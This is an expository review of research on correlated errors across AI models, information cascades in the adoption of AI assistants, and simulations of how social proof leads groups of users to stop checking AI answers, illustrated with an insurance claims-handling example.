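Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters for the earlier findings. They applied item response theory, a method from educational testing, to versions of the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, then predicts each model's chance of answering each question correctly. Jo and colleagues applied it to every answer option separately, which also allows for wrong answers that are unusually tempting. Any agreement beyond these predictions counts as possible monoculture.

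In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues compared this baseline with simpler ones that account for how good the models are but not for how hard the questions are. Accounting for difficulty substantially reduced the excess agreement. For some pairs of models, the excess went from strongly positive to slightly negative, meaning they agreed a little less than expected.

The second experiment shows why this result is not enough to conclude that earlier researchers had mistaken hard questions for shared faults. Jo and colleagues kept the difficulty adjustment but began with only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training. Almost all of the excess agreement among these models vanished, then reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies to the analysis. They found the same pattern with 40 similar models that predicted whether people earned more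 than $50,000.

This is because the method has to estimate how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If OpenAI's models all fail a question because of a shared fault, and there are no other models to compare them with, the question looks hard. The shared fault becomes visible once other models get the question right. Testing only similar models can therefore hide the dependence that researchers are looking for. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement without dependence between models, so researchers must decide in advance which kinds of agreement not to count as dependence.

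Jo and colleagues couldn't determine whether HELM's models show real monoculture, because those models may be too alike to tell. The models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are more varied, and they fell into two clusters. These clusters matched the models' developers and families better than any specialty in particular subjects, and the researchers concluded that some monoculture exists there.

Kim and colleagues' 60% is still an accurate measure of how often wrong models gave the same wrong answer, but by itself it can't establish that the models agree because of something they share rather than because of the questions. Spiro's 0.77 has the same limitation because it doesn't account for how predictable each event was.

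Why two assistants fail on the same claims may not matter much to a handler deciding whether to consult the second one, since it is a poor check either way, but it matters a great deal to the company. If an ambiguous flood clause would confuse any reader, the handlers might have made the same mistake without AI, and a clearer policy would help more than a different product. If the assistants share a fault that people don't, AI caused the joint error, and a person who reads the clause could catch it.

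One way to separate these causes is to measure difficulty without using the models being tested. Kohli measured it by how much the 100 people who labelled each item disagreed. The nine-model panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items more finely. Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty with weaker models. For six leading models, adjusting for difficulty left the correlation between errors almost unchanged on one set of questions (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and reduced it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Both measures are imperfect, since people may agree on an answer for reasons that have little to do with how hard the question is, and weaker models may fail on different questions. But these results make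 it unlikely that difficulty alone explains the shared errors.

Errors in the answer key are another possible explanation, because every good model will seem to make the same mistake if the official answer is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in estimates by 15 small models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the average error per question by only about 5%.

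### Do shared errors reach people?

Correlated errors in AI systems become correlated errors among users only if users accept them. The experiments on cognitive surrender show that many people do. It is much harder to find out how often this happens in ordinary life, where users can ignore the AI, use it for different things or correct it.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that code submitted to contests on the website Kaggle increasingly used the number 42 as a seed between 2019 and mid-2026. A seed is an arbitrary number that lets programmers repeat a process that involves chance. The choice of 42 is an old programmers' joke from a Douglas Adams novel, and Burtch thinks AI assistants may have reinforced the habit. The habit is harmless, and it does not show that programmers are making the same mistakes. Burtch also warns that code can become more alike on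 the surface without the ideas behind it becoming more alike.

Spiro looked for actual errors spreading from the models to the Metaculus community's forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first after the start of February 2023 to see whether it had moved toward the models' forecasts. On average, the community forecasts had moved toward the models', with a correlation of 0.20.

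However, people and models could both have been moving toward the truth. Once Spiro controlled for how each question turned out, the coefficient for the models' influence was 0.023, meaning that when the models' forecast was 10 percentage points above the community's, the community moved toward it by about a quarter of a point. This was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.36), so a coefficient this large could easily have arisen by chance if the models had no influence.

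The models may still have influenced the community, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, which includes both no influence and three times the estimated influence. If the true value were 0.023, a study of this size would have only about a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro estimates that detecting it reliably would take around 500 questions. The test is more useful for ruling out large effects. If the community had moved a fifth of the way toward the models' forecasts, the coefficient would have been about 0.2, far outside the interval.

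Even this applies only to an unusual group. Metaculus forecasters are experienced, and as a community they were much more accurate than the models, so they had good reason not to defer to them. The community forecast is also a median weighted toward recent predictions, and it may barely move if a minority copies a chatbot. The second forecast came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, and Spiro measured the models' influence using systems that didn't exist at the time. If early users copied mistakes peculiar to ChatGPT, this test could have missed it.

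People and AI systems may also share errors because the systems learned them from people. Spiro compared how much the models and the community overestimated the probability of events in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were already similar, with a correlation of 0.87. Copying should have kept the patterns similar, but the correlation afterwards was −0.28. With only five subjects, the change could easily be chance. If models do learn common human errors from their training data, a model may confirm a mistake its user was already inclined to make, which would make her more confident without changing her answer.

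Since people already make many of the same mistakes, a good AI can also make their errors *less* alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In the second experiment, novices who had AI help with earlier diagnoses made fewer errors in common when they later worked without it. The timing of the help seems to matter, because in the first experiment AI assistance during training improved individual accuracy but left novices with more errors in common than assistance during diagnosis did.

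## What happens when people judge an AI by how many others use it?

People who can't test an AI system well may judge it by how many others use it. This is often sensible, since some of those users probably had evidence that it works. But others may have adopted it only because they saw someone else do so, and their choices add no evidence. Two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, presented models of information cascades, in which reasonable people all copy a few early choices that are sometimes wrong.

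### How two choices can decide the rest

Suppose a large insurer lets its claims handlers decide, one after another, whether to use a new AI assistant. The assistant is either good, meaning that handlers would do better with it than without it, or bad, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each handler privately tries the assistant on a few old claims, and this trial correctly indicates whether it is good or bad 70% of the time. Later handlers can see whether earlier handlers adopted the assistant but not how their trials went. This scenario adapts the basic example in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), to an AI assistant.

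The first handler can judge the assistant only by her own trial. If she adopts it, the second handler can infer that her trial went well. If his trial also went well, he adopts the assistant too. If his went badly, the two results cancel out, and he considers the assistant equally likely to be good or bad. The model assumes that an indifferent person follows their own trial result, so he rejects it. Either way, his choice reveals how his trial went.

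If both adopt, the third handler knows that two trials went well. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the assistant is good and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it is bad, so the chance that it is good is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. If her own trial goes badly, it cancels one of the two good results and the chance falls to 0.70, which is still high enough for her to adopt the assistant. Because she adopts it whether her trial goes well or badly, the fourth handler learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him face the same decision with the same evidence.

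If the first two handlers disagree, their results cancel and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one choice leads the other by two. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) treats the lead as a random walk that moves one step up or down with each choice until it reaches plus two or minus two.

We can find the chance of a wrong cascade by taking the handlers in pairs. Both trials in a pair are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, and the next pair begins from even odds. A cascade starts when a pair agrees, so the chance that it is wrong is 0.09 / 0.58, or 0.155. On average, only about 3.4 handlers act on their own trials before a cascade starts, no matter how many come later.

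Copying still helps each handler, because the cascade is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% for a single trial. Given what each of them knows, handlers in a wrong cascade aren't over-relying on the assistant. But if a hundred handlers had shared their trial results, they would almost certainly have found out that the assistant was bad. By copying, each handler makes the best choice for herself but unintentionally withholds evidence that the others could have used.

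Banerjee's model is closer to a choice among a very large number of AI products. People can pick any point on a continuous scale, but only one point gives any benefit, and some people have no information about which one it is. Early choosers can settle on a wrong point, and the rest then follow them.

Cascades also occur in the laboratory. In experiments by Anderson and Holt, people took turns privately drawing a ball from a container that held either two red balls and one green or two green and one red. Each person put the ball back, then announced which mix they thought the container held. People often went along with earlier announcements even when their own ball suggested the other mix.

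### Why cascades break suddenly

Once a cascade has started, new adopters add no evidence about whether the assistant is good. Even if a thousand handlers use it, the next one should still put the chance that it is good at 0.845, as the third handler did. Suppose the insurer then circulates an audit that finds the assistant bad, and such audits are right 70% of the time. The audit cancels one of the two good trials behind the cascade and brings the belief back to 0.70. A handler whose own trial goes badly is then back at even odds, so she follows her trial and rejects the assistant, and private trials affect decisions for the first time since the cascade began.

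Bikhchandani and colleagues call this property fragility. If the thousand handlers had published their trials, one more audit of the same quality would have made hardly any difference.

The audit leaves open whether handlers will keep adopting the assistant. If they believe there is a 70% chance that it is good, there is a 79% chance that later trials restore the cascade of adoption and a 21% chance that they start a cascade of rejection. A reversal is much more likely if the assistant is bad (59%) than if it is good (5%). An unfavorable report can stop adoption immediately if such reports are right more than about 93% of the time, because even a handler whose own trial went well should then reject the assistant. News that an assistant has been applying a withdrawn flood clause is at least this reliable for flood claims, because anyone can look up the clause.

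Each person in the 1992 models chooses only once, so the models explain why newcomers stop adopting an AI better than why existing users leave it. But the same reasoning can cover a second decision. Suppose all thousand handlers reconsider on the day of the weaker audit, and each remembers their own trial. Those whose trials went badly had followed earlier choices, and now they have reason to act on their doubts. About 300 would leave if the assistant is good and about 700 if it is bad. The remaining handlers could then use the number who left to judge the assistant's quality, which the original cascade had hidden. If 700 left, the other 300 should probably follow.

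Widespread rejection is fragile too. If the first two handlers had rejected the assistant, belief that it was good would have stuck at 0.155 and everyone after them would have rejected it. This happens to a good assistant 15.5% of the time. One favorable audit would raise belief to 0.30, and handlers whose trials went well would start using it. A good AI could therefore go unused for years and then spread quickly after modest good news.

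Social proof changes what people want rather than what they believe, and it should make a habit harder to break. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that pressure to conform tends to stabilize practices. If a weak report is enough to end a long-standing habit, people were probably drawing inferences from one another's choices and not just trying to fit in.

### When the crowd has been asking the same AI

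The handlers' trials were independent. If many of them had instead asked the same chatbot which assistant to use, their choices would all reflect the same piece of evidence. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models this kind of crowd, using the example of financial analysts who decide in turn whether to recommend a stock. Some analysts have independent signals, while the others all see one signal from the same AI. Everyone can see the earlier recommendations, but nobody knows which analysts used the AI.

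The shared signal makes a run of identical choices more likely, which Wang calls echo-herding. The opposing echo-discount effect arises because sensible observers know this and give such a run less weight.

The discount can be very large. Suppose ten people pick the same assistant without seeing one another's choices. If each ran an independent trial that is right 70% of the time, the odds that they are right are nearly 4,800 to 1. If they all asked one chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the odds are only 4 to 1. An observer who initially thinks these two explanations are equally likely should end up at about 4.1 to 1, barely better than if she knew they had all asked the chatbot. Ten people with one source always agree, whereas ten independent trials all agree only about 3% of the time, so their unanimity is strong evidence that they share a source.

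The outcome in Wang's model depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the independent signals. Suppose the signals are again right 70% of the time.

If the AI is right less than 70% of the time, the analysts who use it start following earlier choices before the independent analysts do. The AI's signal therefore never becomes public, and observers can't tell repeated information from new evidence. When indifferent people follow their own signals, any number of AI users makes a wrong cascade more likely than without AI. If indifferent people choose at random instead, a small share of AI users makes a wrong cascade less likely, because observers discount what they see and more independent analysts act on their own signals before a cascade starts. Once more than half of the analysts use the AI, wrong cascades become more likely than without it.

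If the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time, its signal decides the outcome. An AI of exactly that accuracy is as informative as two independent signals, so a more accurate one can cancel the first analyst's signal and still outweigh the next. An analyst who uses it will therefore go against even a very long run of choices if the AI's signal contradicts those choices. Everyone can then infer the AI's signal, and they follow it, so the chance of a wrong cascade is the AI's error rate. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the crowd goes wrong 10% of the time. This is better than 15.5%, but a thousand independent analysts can't improve on it. The number of AI users affects only how soon others can infer the AI's signal.

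When the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%, independent analysts still have reason to use their own signals after the AI's signal is revealed, so their choices can sometimes correct the AI. Within this range, greater accuracy usually reduces the risk of a wrong cascade, but at certain points it changes how many further choices are needed to start one, and the risk jumps. Wang finds jumps of 2.9 and 3.8 percentage points when one analyst in ten uses the AI.

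The larger jump comes at 84.5% accuracy, where the chance of a wrong cascade rises from about 11.7% to 15.5%. Above that accuracy, everyone else follows the AI's signal as soon as it comes out, whatever they know themselves. The AI has to be right about 88.3% of the time before the risk falls back to 11.7%. These figures depend on everyone knowing how accurate the AI is and how many people use it, so readers should not expect a jump at 84.5% in a real office. But the example shows that a better adviser can lead to worse group decisions if people stop contributing what they know.

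*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler case in which everyone sees the same AI verdict, such as a label predicting whether a news story is true. If the AI is at least as accurate as a person's own impression, the first user follows it and so does everyone else, so the crowd is right exactly when the AI is right. If people's impressions are right 70% of the time and the AI is less accurate than that, the crowd ends up right 88.6% of the time when the AI is right and 62.0% of the time when it is wrong. Raising an AI's accuracy above that of its users therefore reduces the number of AI errors but makes the remaining ones much harder for the crowd to correct.

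Lu and colleagues find in simulations that showing different users different AI signals keeps the crowd's judgments more informative. Their theory assumes the signals are independent, so the overlap in different models' errors would reduce the benefit.

### Evidence from earlier technologies

Researchers have looked for herding in the adoption of e-commerce, wikis and social networks. None of this evidence concerns present AI.

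Some of the evidence comes from the stock market. In *Sequential Adoption Theory*, Walden and Browne (2009) report their earlier finding that investors' reactions to one firm's e-commerce announcement strongly predicted their reactions to another firm's announcement the next day. In a separate paper, they tested a cascade model on the adoption of e-commerce technologies and concluded that cascades play a large role. But enthusiasm for the internet rose and fell across the whole market in those years, which could also have made investors react alike on successive days.

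The 2009 paper reports a simulation in which buyers choose in turn between two technologies, and their private impressions can be weak or strong, not just good or bad. A buyer acting alone would choose the better technology 69% of the time. Over 1,000 runs, the 100th buyer chose it 96.4% of the time. Buyers do much better than in the 1992 model because occasionally one has an impression strong enough to go against everyone before them.

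Walden and Browne tested the effect of a dissenter by making the 25th buyer do the opposite of the 24th. The share of correct choices fell from 93% for the 24th buyer to 59% for the 26th. Anyone who defies a long run of choices has probably seen strong evidence against it, so the next buyer gives the dissenter's choice a lot of weight. Cascades toward the correct choice usually recover, since most later buyers' own impressions favor it, but cascades toward the wrong choice often don't. In this model, a sudden reversal can therefore start among the buyers themselves, without an audit or a news report.

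The cost of adopting a bad technology also affects how many buyers adopt a good one. When adopting a bad technology cost five times as much as missing a good one, the 100th buyer adopted a good technology only 78.5% of the time. When it cost 100 times as much, almost no one adopted a good technology. But if the first ten buyers faced the lower cost and later ones the higher cost, the early adoptions led many later buyers to adopt too. Walden and Browne suggest that this is one reason vendors give away trial copies. A free version of a chatbot could have the same effect on companies that would otherwise consider AI too risky.

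Dividing the buyers into groups made them less accurate but also reduced the chance that almost all of them would choose wrong. In groups of ten that couldn't see one another, 81% of choices were correct, compared with 93% in one group of 100.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Herd Behavior in the Adoption and Continued Use*, Sun (2013) studied how people responded to PBwiki, a website that lets groups edit shared pages. Everyone read a description of its features. One group learned nothing about other users, another read that millions of people used PBwiki, and a third also read that its customers included Harvard and the United Nations. Sun then asked about their beliefs and plans, and surveyed them again after they had had a chance to use PBwiki.

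People who had read about other users were significantly more inclined to imitate them (*p* = 0.003). A model that included herding explained 59% of the variation in people's intentions to use PBwiki, compared with 41% for a model without it. People later returned to some of the initial beliefs they had set aside, as cascade theory would suggest, but this didn't necessarily make the user base collapse. Sun concluded that imitation can be a reasonable way to find a good enough technology.

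*Revisiting How Perceived Uncertainty and Herd Behavior Influence Technology Choice* points out that uncertainty had no direct effect on imitation in Sun's study, and that a 2020 study by Vedadi and Warkentin found less imitation among people who were more uncertain. Both results are awkward for the theory, which predicts that uncertainty increases imitation because people with poor evidence of their own have the most to gain from copying.

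Darban, Kim and Koksal (2021), in *When the technology abandonment intentions remitted*, studied what happens after people join a herd. They told participants that Ello, a social network, was gaining 40,000 users an hour and that celebrities and large companies had joined. In a later survey, some participants also read how many people had stopped using Ello. Participants' intentions to abandon Ello depended on how well they thought it suited social networking, whether they saw it as a niche product, and whether they had observed a critical mass of people leaving.

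This is the most direct evidence here that people take account of others' departures, but it measures intentions, and people often stay with a service they intend to leave. PBwiki and Ello also become more useful as more people join. The researchers asked about this benefit in both surveys so they could allow for it, but the results are still harder to apply to a claims assistant, which works equally well however many people use it.

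People may also copy others more readily when adopting something than when abandoning it. Sun cites a 2001 study by Rao, Greve and Davis, who found that Wall Street analysts relied on others' choices when deciding to start covering a company but not when deciding to drop one.

Regret about following the crowd can also lead people to a rival product. Zou, Sun and Fang (2022), in *Satisfaction to Stay, Regret to Switch*, followed users in Asia and Europe who had chosen between competing products, including free software and paid hardware. Satisfaction was more closely related to staying with a product, and regret to switching. A person can be satisfied with a product and still wish they had chosen another. An office that regrets adopting a popular AI assistant without comparing it with others may therefore switch to a rival instead of abandoning AI.

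### Do the model's assumptions hold for AI?

Unlike the handlers in the model, real colleagues discuss their trials. Li (2004), in *Informational Cascades in IT Adoption*, argues that conversation makes wrong cascades less likely and easier to overturn, at least among people who want to help one another. Rival companies have less reason to be candid, and a company that has spent heavily on an AI system may prefer to describe it as a success. Cascades should therefore be weaker within a team than across an industry where companies learn about one another's results mainly from press releases.

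Some choices are also much easier to see than others. Walden and Browne point out that when the alternative to a new technology is to carry on as before, an observer can't tell whether someone has rejected it or never considered it. A handler who tried an AI assistant and gave it up looks the same as one who never opened it. People who count the visible adopters but overlook these rejections will overestimate the assistant, even if each adopter had independent evidence. Checking can also be hard to see, so a newcomer may wrongly conclude that colleagues accept the AI's answers without verifying them.

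Real users don't choose in a fixed order, and most can change their minds. They can wait to see what happens to others, try the assistant on ten claims, or use it for burst pipes but not for floods. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when options are more finely graded, people's choices usually reveal more about what they know, so later users can learn more from them. If every difference in belief produced a visible difference in behavior, there would be no cascade. But a popular intermediate option can sometimes start a cascade sooner. If everyone signs up for a cheap pilot because everyone else has, the number of pilots is very weak evidence of whether the AI works.

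Published test results are a more serious departure from the model. AI systems have public leaderboards, and a company can also commission its own test. A reliable test on the relevant task would outweigh the two trials behind a cascade, so people would have little reason to count users. A general leaderboard is much less useful, because a handler needs to know how well an assistant reads flood clauses. Companies also see the same leaderboard, so if a hundred of them choose the same AI because it came first, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the ranking.

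Experience should also correct a wrong cascade, if users can tell how well the AI has worked. In the 1992 models, nobody learns how earlier choices turned out, whereas a handler who has used an assistant for months should know a lot about it. But Li notes that returns on investment in information technology are often hard to measure and may take years to appear. Users who have stopped checking an AI also miss most of its errors, so others can mistake widespread unchecked use for satisfaction based on experience, even if few users have recent evidence about the AI's accuracy.

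In the model, the assistant also stays the same. Developers update real AI systems often, so last year's adopters may have been judging a different product. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models in which the right choice changes occasionally and people's behavior changes much more often. Each update gives people a reason to doubt a belief that was based on little evidence, even if the update did not change the assistant's accuracy.

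Finally, the model's users weigh every piece of evidence correctly, unlike real people. Lu and colleagues checked this with data from an earlier experiment in which people judged 480 sequences of news items, with 11 people in each sequence. In two of the three conditions, participants saw an AI's prediction as well as earlier participants' judgments. The AI was right 75% of the time, while people's own impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, so perfectly rational users would have followed the AI every time.

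People who saw the AI's prediction after forming their own impression gave it, on average, about half as much weight as that impression. A rational user would have given it as much weight as about 18 independent impressions. People weighted one AI prediction as much as about 3.5 earlier people's judgments, or about six if they saw the AI first. A minority trusted the AI more than themselves, enough to start a cascade if they came first. People who overrate their own impressions make cascades less likely because they keep adding private evidence to the public record, although impressions this close to chance add very little.

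People can also overestimate how much the crowd knows. Lu and colleagues compare an observer who understands that later choices may be copies with a naive one who counts each choice as new evidence. A naive handler who saw a thousand colleagues using an assistant would be practically certain that it was good. An unfavorable audit with 70% reliability would cancel only one of those thousand pieces of evidence, so she would ignore it. The fragility in the 1992 model therefore depends on people realizing how little the crowd knows. Naive users would stay with a bad assistant through many weak warnings. If the handler counted each colleague who left as evidence against the assistant instead of for it, about 500 would have to leave before she again thought it equally likely to be good or bad.

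## Does seeing others skip checks make a whole group stop checking?

When a newcomer stops looking up clauses because nobody else does, her colleagues see one more person who doesn't check, which may make them less likely to check too. Unlike an information cascade, this can happen without anyone forming a higher opinion of the assistant. Biswas built a simulation to find out when this could lead a whole group to over-rely on AI.

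### How the simulation works

The simulation follows 400 artificial users, or agents, through 100 rounds. Each round, every agent gets a task and either works alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or verifies it. Answers are scored from 0 to 1, as before. Agents differ in ability and in how well they spot errors. Both agents and the AI do worse on harder tasks.

Each agent has a belief about how often the AI is right, partly right or wrong. The agent's trust is the average score this belief implies. The agent uses this trust to value each option. Accepting an answer is worth the agent's trust minus a penalty for using the AI. Verifying has a higher expected score but a larger penalty, especially on hard tasks. Working alone is worth the agent's own chance of success minus the effort.

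Agents usually, but not always, choose the option with the highest value. A parameter called decisiveness (θ) sets how consistently they do so. At Biswas's usual setting of θ = 10, an agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one option as another that is worth 0.1 less.

The agent then updates its belief. It learns how good the answer was if it verified it, but if it accepted the answer unchecked, it gets weaker evidence and may record the answer as better than it was. An agent that rarely checks can therefore stay too trusting, as a real person can.

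Neighbors in a network also influence each agent in two ways. They share evidence about how well the AI has worked, which changes the agent's trust. They can also exert social proof, which makes accepting answers unchecked more attractive without changing trust. Biswas models this by multiplying the share of neighbors who accepted an answer unchecked in the previous round by a number *s*, and adding the result to the value of accepting. If *s* is 0.3 and every neighbor skipped the check, accepting becomes as attractive as if the agent expected the AI's average score to be 0.3 higher.

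### Shared experience and social proof

Biswas first tested whether contact between agents was enough to cause over-reliance, using a poor AI and hard tasks. The over-reliance score is an average over all choices, where an answer accepted unchecked counts as 1 if wrong and 0.5 if partly right. Without social proof, the score was 0.30 or 0.31 whether the network linked agents at random or had a few very well-connected agents, and whether or not agents could count the same source more than once. Sharing experience made agents' trust more similar but didn't change its average.

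For example, if one handler's trust is 0.9 and another's is 0.5, and each moves a quarter of the way toward the other, they end up at 0.8 and 0.6. The average is still 0.7. Biswas proves that the average stays the same in any group whose members all have the same total influence. This also holds on average in groups with hubs, as long as the hubs' evidence about the AI is no more or less favorable than anyone else's.

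Influential people can shift a group's average trust if they pass on opinions instead of experience. Suppose a supervisor has trust of 0.9 and two handlers each have trust of 0.5. If both handlers move halfway toward the supervisor, whose trust doesn't change, the average rises from 0.63 to 0.77. If the supervisor's trust were 0.1 instead, the average would fall from 0.37 to 0.23.

The simulated hubs had smaller effects. When agents moved toward their neighbors' opinions, hubs that started very trusting raised the group's final trust from 0.530 to 0.549. Hubs that started skeptical lowered it to 0.455 and cut the over-reliance score from 0.299 to 0.272. Trusting hubs changed behavior less than skeptical ones because the extra trust rarely changed which option an agent preferred. When hubs could share only experience, even very trusting ones had little effect, since everyone's trust kept returning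 to the level the AI's performance supported.

Shared experience can still mislead people whose work differs. A handler who deals with floods but hears mostly from colleagues who deal with burst pipes may come to trust the assistant too much, even if they all report honestly.

Social proof had a far larger effect. As *s* rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of choices in which agents checked the AI's answer fell from 0.29 to 0.002, and the over-reliance score rose from 0.30 to 0.52, even though neither the AI nor the agents had become less able. The result was about the same with and without hubs.

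The top of this range is extreme, however. When *s* is 0.6 and no neighbor checks, an agent that expects the AI to score 0.5 treats unchecked use as if the AI would score 1.1, which is above a perfect score. An *s* of 0.3 still reduced verification to 0.04.

### When a group tips

Biswas also studied a simpler version that can be solved on paper. People either accept the AI's answer unchecked or are careful, and they are all alike. Let *u* be the share who accept unchecked, and let *c* be how much more being careful is worth when social proof plays no part. Accepting is then worth *su* − *c* more than being careful, and the group settles where

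*u* = σ(θ(*su* − *c*)).

The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The right side of the equation gives the share of people who will accept the AI's output without checking it after seeing a share *u* do so. If the two sides differ, the share of people who skip checks keeps changing.

The equation comes from the economists Brock and Durlauf. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, they showed that a group can have several self-consistent patterns of behavior once the desire to conform passes a threshold.

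Suppose θ = 10, *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.3. If 60% of an office accepts answers unchecked, the formula gives 65% for the next round, and the share keeps climbing until it reaches about 93%. If 40% accept answers unchecked, the formula gives 35%, and the share falls to about 7%. The same office with the same assistant can therefore end up almost always checking or almost never checking, depending on how many people skip checks at the start.

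A group can have two stable states only if, at some level of *u*, a rise of one percentage point in unchecked use leads to a further rise of more than one point. This further rise is θ*su*(1 − *u*) points. Because *u*(1 − *u*) is at most a quarter, θ*s* must be greater than 4. In the example, θ*s* is 6.

The value of *c* matters too. The response is exactly one point for one when

*u* = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/(θ*s*))),

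which gives 0.211 and 0.789. Rearranging the original equation gives *c* = *su* − (1/θ) ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)), and putting in these two shares gives values for *c* of about 0.258 and 0.342. Between these values, both states are stable. Below 0.258 the group always ends up with mostly unchecked use, and above 0.342 it always ends up mostly careful.

A temporary problem can then have an effect that lasts after the problem ends, which is called hysteresis. Suppose *c* is 0.3 and only 7% of answers go unchecked. A storm brings a backlog of claims, which makes checking more of a burden and lowers *c* to 0.25. The unchecked share rises to about 96%. When the backlog clears and *c* returns to 0.3, the share falls only to 93%. Most handlers would go back to checking only if *c* rose above 0.342, which means being careful would have to be more attractive than it was before the storm.

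Differences between people can also decide whether a habit spreads. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join first. The same idea applies to skipping checks. Suppose one of forty handlers skips checks regardless of what the others do, another skips them after seeing one colleague do so, another after seeing two, and so on up to thirty-nine. All forty will stop checking. But if the handler who needed to see one colleague now needs to see two, only the first handler stops, even though the other thirty-nine thresholds are unchanged.

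### Why the full simulation changed gradually

The full simulation showed no hysteresis. Verification fell smoothly as social proof strengthened, and groups that started with low trust in the AI ended in the same state as groups that started with high trust. This was true at every value of *s* that Biswas tried, even when θ was 30.

In the equation, *c* is the same for everyone. In the simulation it varies with an agent's trust and skill and with the task, so a small rise in unchecked use changes the behavior of only the few agents who were close to indifferent. Biswas shows that such differences act like a reduction in θ*s*. If they reduce it by more than a third, the example's value falls from 6 to below 4 and the second stable state disappears. Chance also affects the outcome in a group of 400. Another possibility is that *c* falls outside the narrow range that allows two stable states.

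Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make threshold models less sensitive to small differences between groups. In the office where only one handler stopped checking, a second handler might skip a check on a busy day. That would be enough to persuade the two handlers who needed to see two others skip, and the habit could then spread to everyone.

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) presents another model in which people influence one another's checking, but without a sudden change. Each person chooses how much effort to put into verification, and that effort benefits them more when their neighbors verify too. Suppose each extra unit of effort by a person's neighbors leads that person to add half a unit. Someone who would make one unit of effort alone will make two in the group, because the additions of a half, a quarter, an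 eighth and so on sum to one. As long as people add less than one unit for each extra unit from their neighbors, there is only one equilibrium. Anything that discourages checking then has a larger effect in a group than on one person alone, but the effect reverses when the cause goes away.

Bos and Bosi also assume that checking becomes less rewarding as AI becomes more common or less accurate, so people in their model check less when the AI gets worse. This could happen if errors are tedious to trace, but people could also plausibly check more, since a worse AI gives a careful user more errors to find.

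If Biswas's full simulation is the better guide, managers probably won't see an obvious moment when staff stop checking. Biswas expects over-reliance to build up gradually, which makes it harder to notice.

### Which remedies worked in the simulation?

Biswas tested three remedies on agents with a poor AI and hard tasks, with *s* at 0.3. The first made checking visible, so that agents found it more attractive when their neighbors checked. The second weakened the social proof for unchecked use by 40%. The third reduced the effort of checking by three-quarters.

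| Condition | Share of choices verified | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Visible verification | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Weaker social proof | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Cheaper checks | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Making checks easier helped least, according to Biswas, because it leaves the social pull toward unchecked use in place. The difference in the remedies' strength also helps explain the result. On a typical hard task, easier checks made checking about 0.11 more attractive, while the pull from neighbors who all skipped checks was 0.3. Visible verification could add as much as 1.0, about nine times the effect of easier checks, so it is not surprising that it worked better.

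Weakening social proof is a fairer comparison because it removed at most 0.12 of the pull, about the same as the reduction from making checks easier. It did only modestly better.

Regret, the value agents lose compared with their best choice, is also an awkward way to measure the effect of making checks easier. Easier checks often make the best choice more valuable, so an agent who still doesn't check falls further short of it. Regret can therefore rise even though nobody is worse off than before.

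Visible verification has limits too. With weaker settings, Biswas found only a partial recovery, and agents all verified only above a tipping point. It also helps little in an office where almost nobody checks, because there is almost no checking to see. Even when all agents in the simulation verified, regret was still 0.07, so some of them would have done better to accept the answer or work alone.

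### When users stop checking and the AI gets worse

Biswas did not fit the model to data on real users, so its figures don't predict how quickly an actual office would stop checking. The AI's quality also stays the same throughout each run, so the model can explain how over-reliance builds up, but not why a group would suddenly abandon an AI that has become worse or failed publicly.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents another model, in which the AI's quality depends on whether users check. Users and the companies that create AI play a ten-round game. A creator offers either a safe or an unsafe product. A user can always use the product without checking, never use it, or check every round and stop using it after unsafe behavior. A user can also cut back to checking a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row, or give up on the product after three unsafe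 rounds and check only occasionally whether it has improved. Bashir and colleagues equate trust with reduced monitoring, which is closer to what other researchers call reliance.

In the main example, a user gains 4 points per round from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A creator earns 4 points per round from each user. The creator loses 0.5 by making the product safe, but is fined only 0.1 if it is unsafe.

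If users never check, creators earn 3.9 points per round from an unsafe product and 3.5 from a safe one. If users check every round, a creator with an unsafe product loses them after the first round and averages only 0.39. With these numbers, and if everyone at least tries the product, a safe product earns creators more once about 11% of users check.

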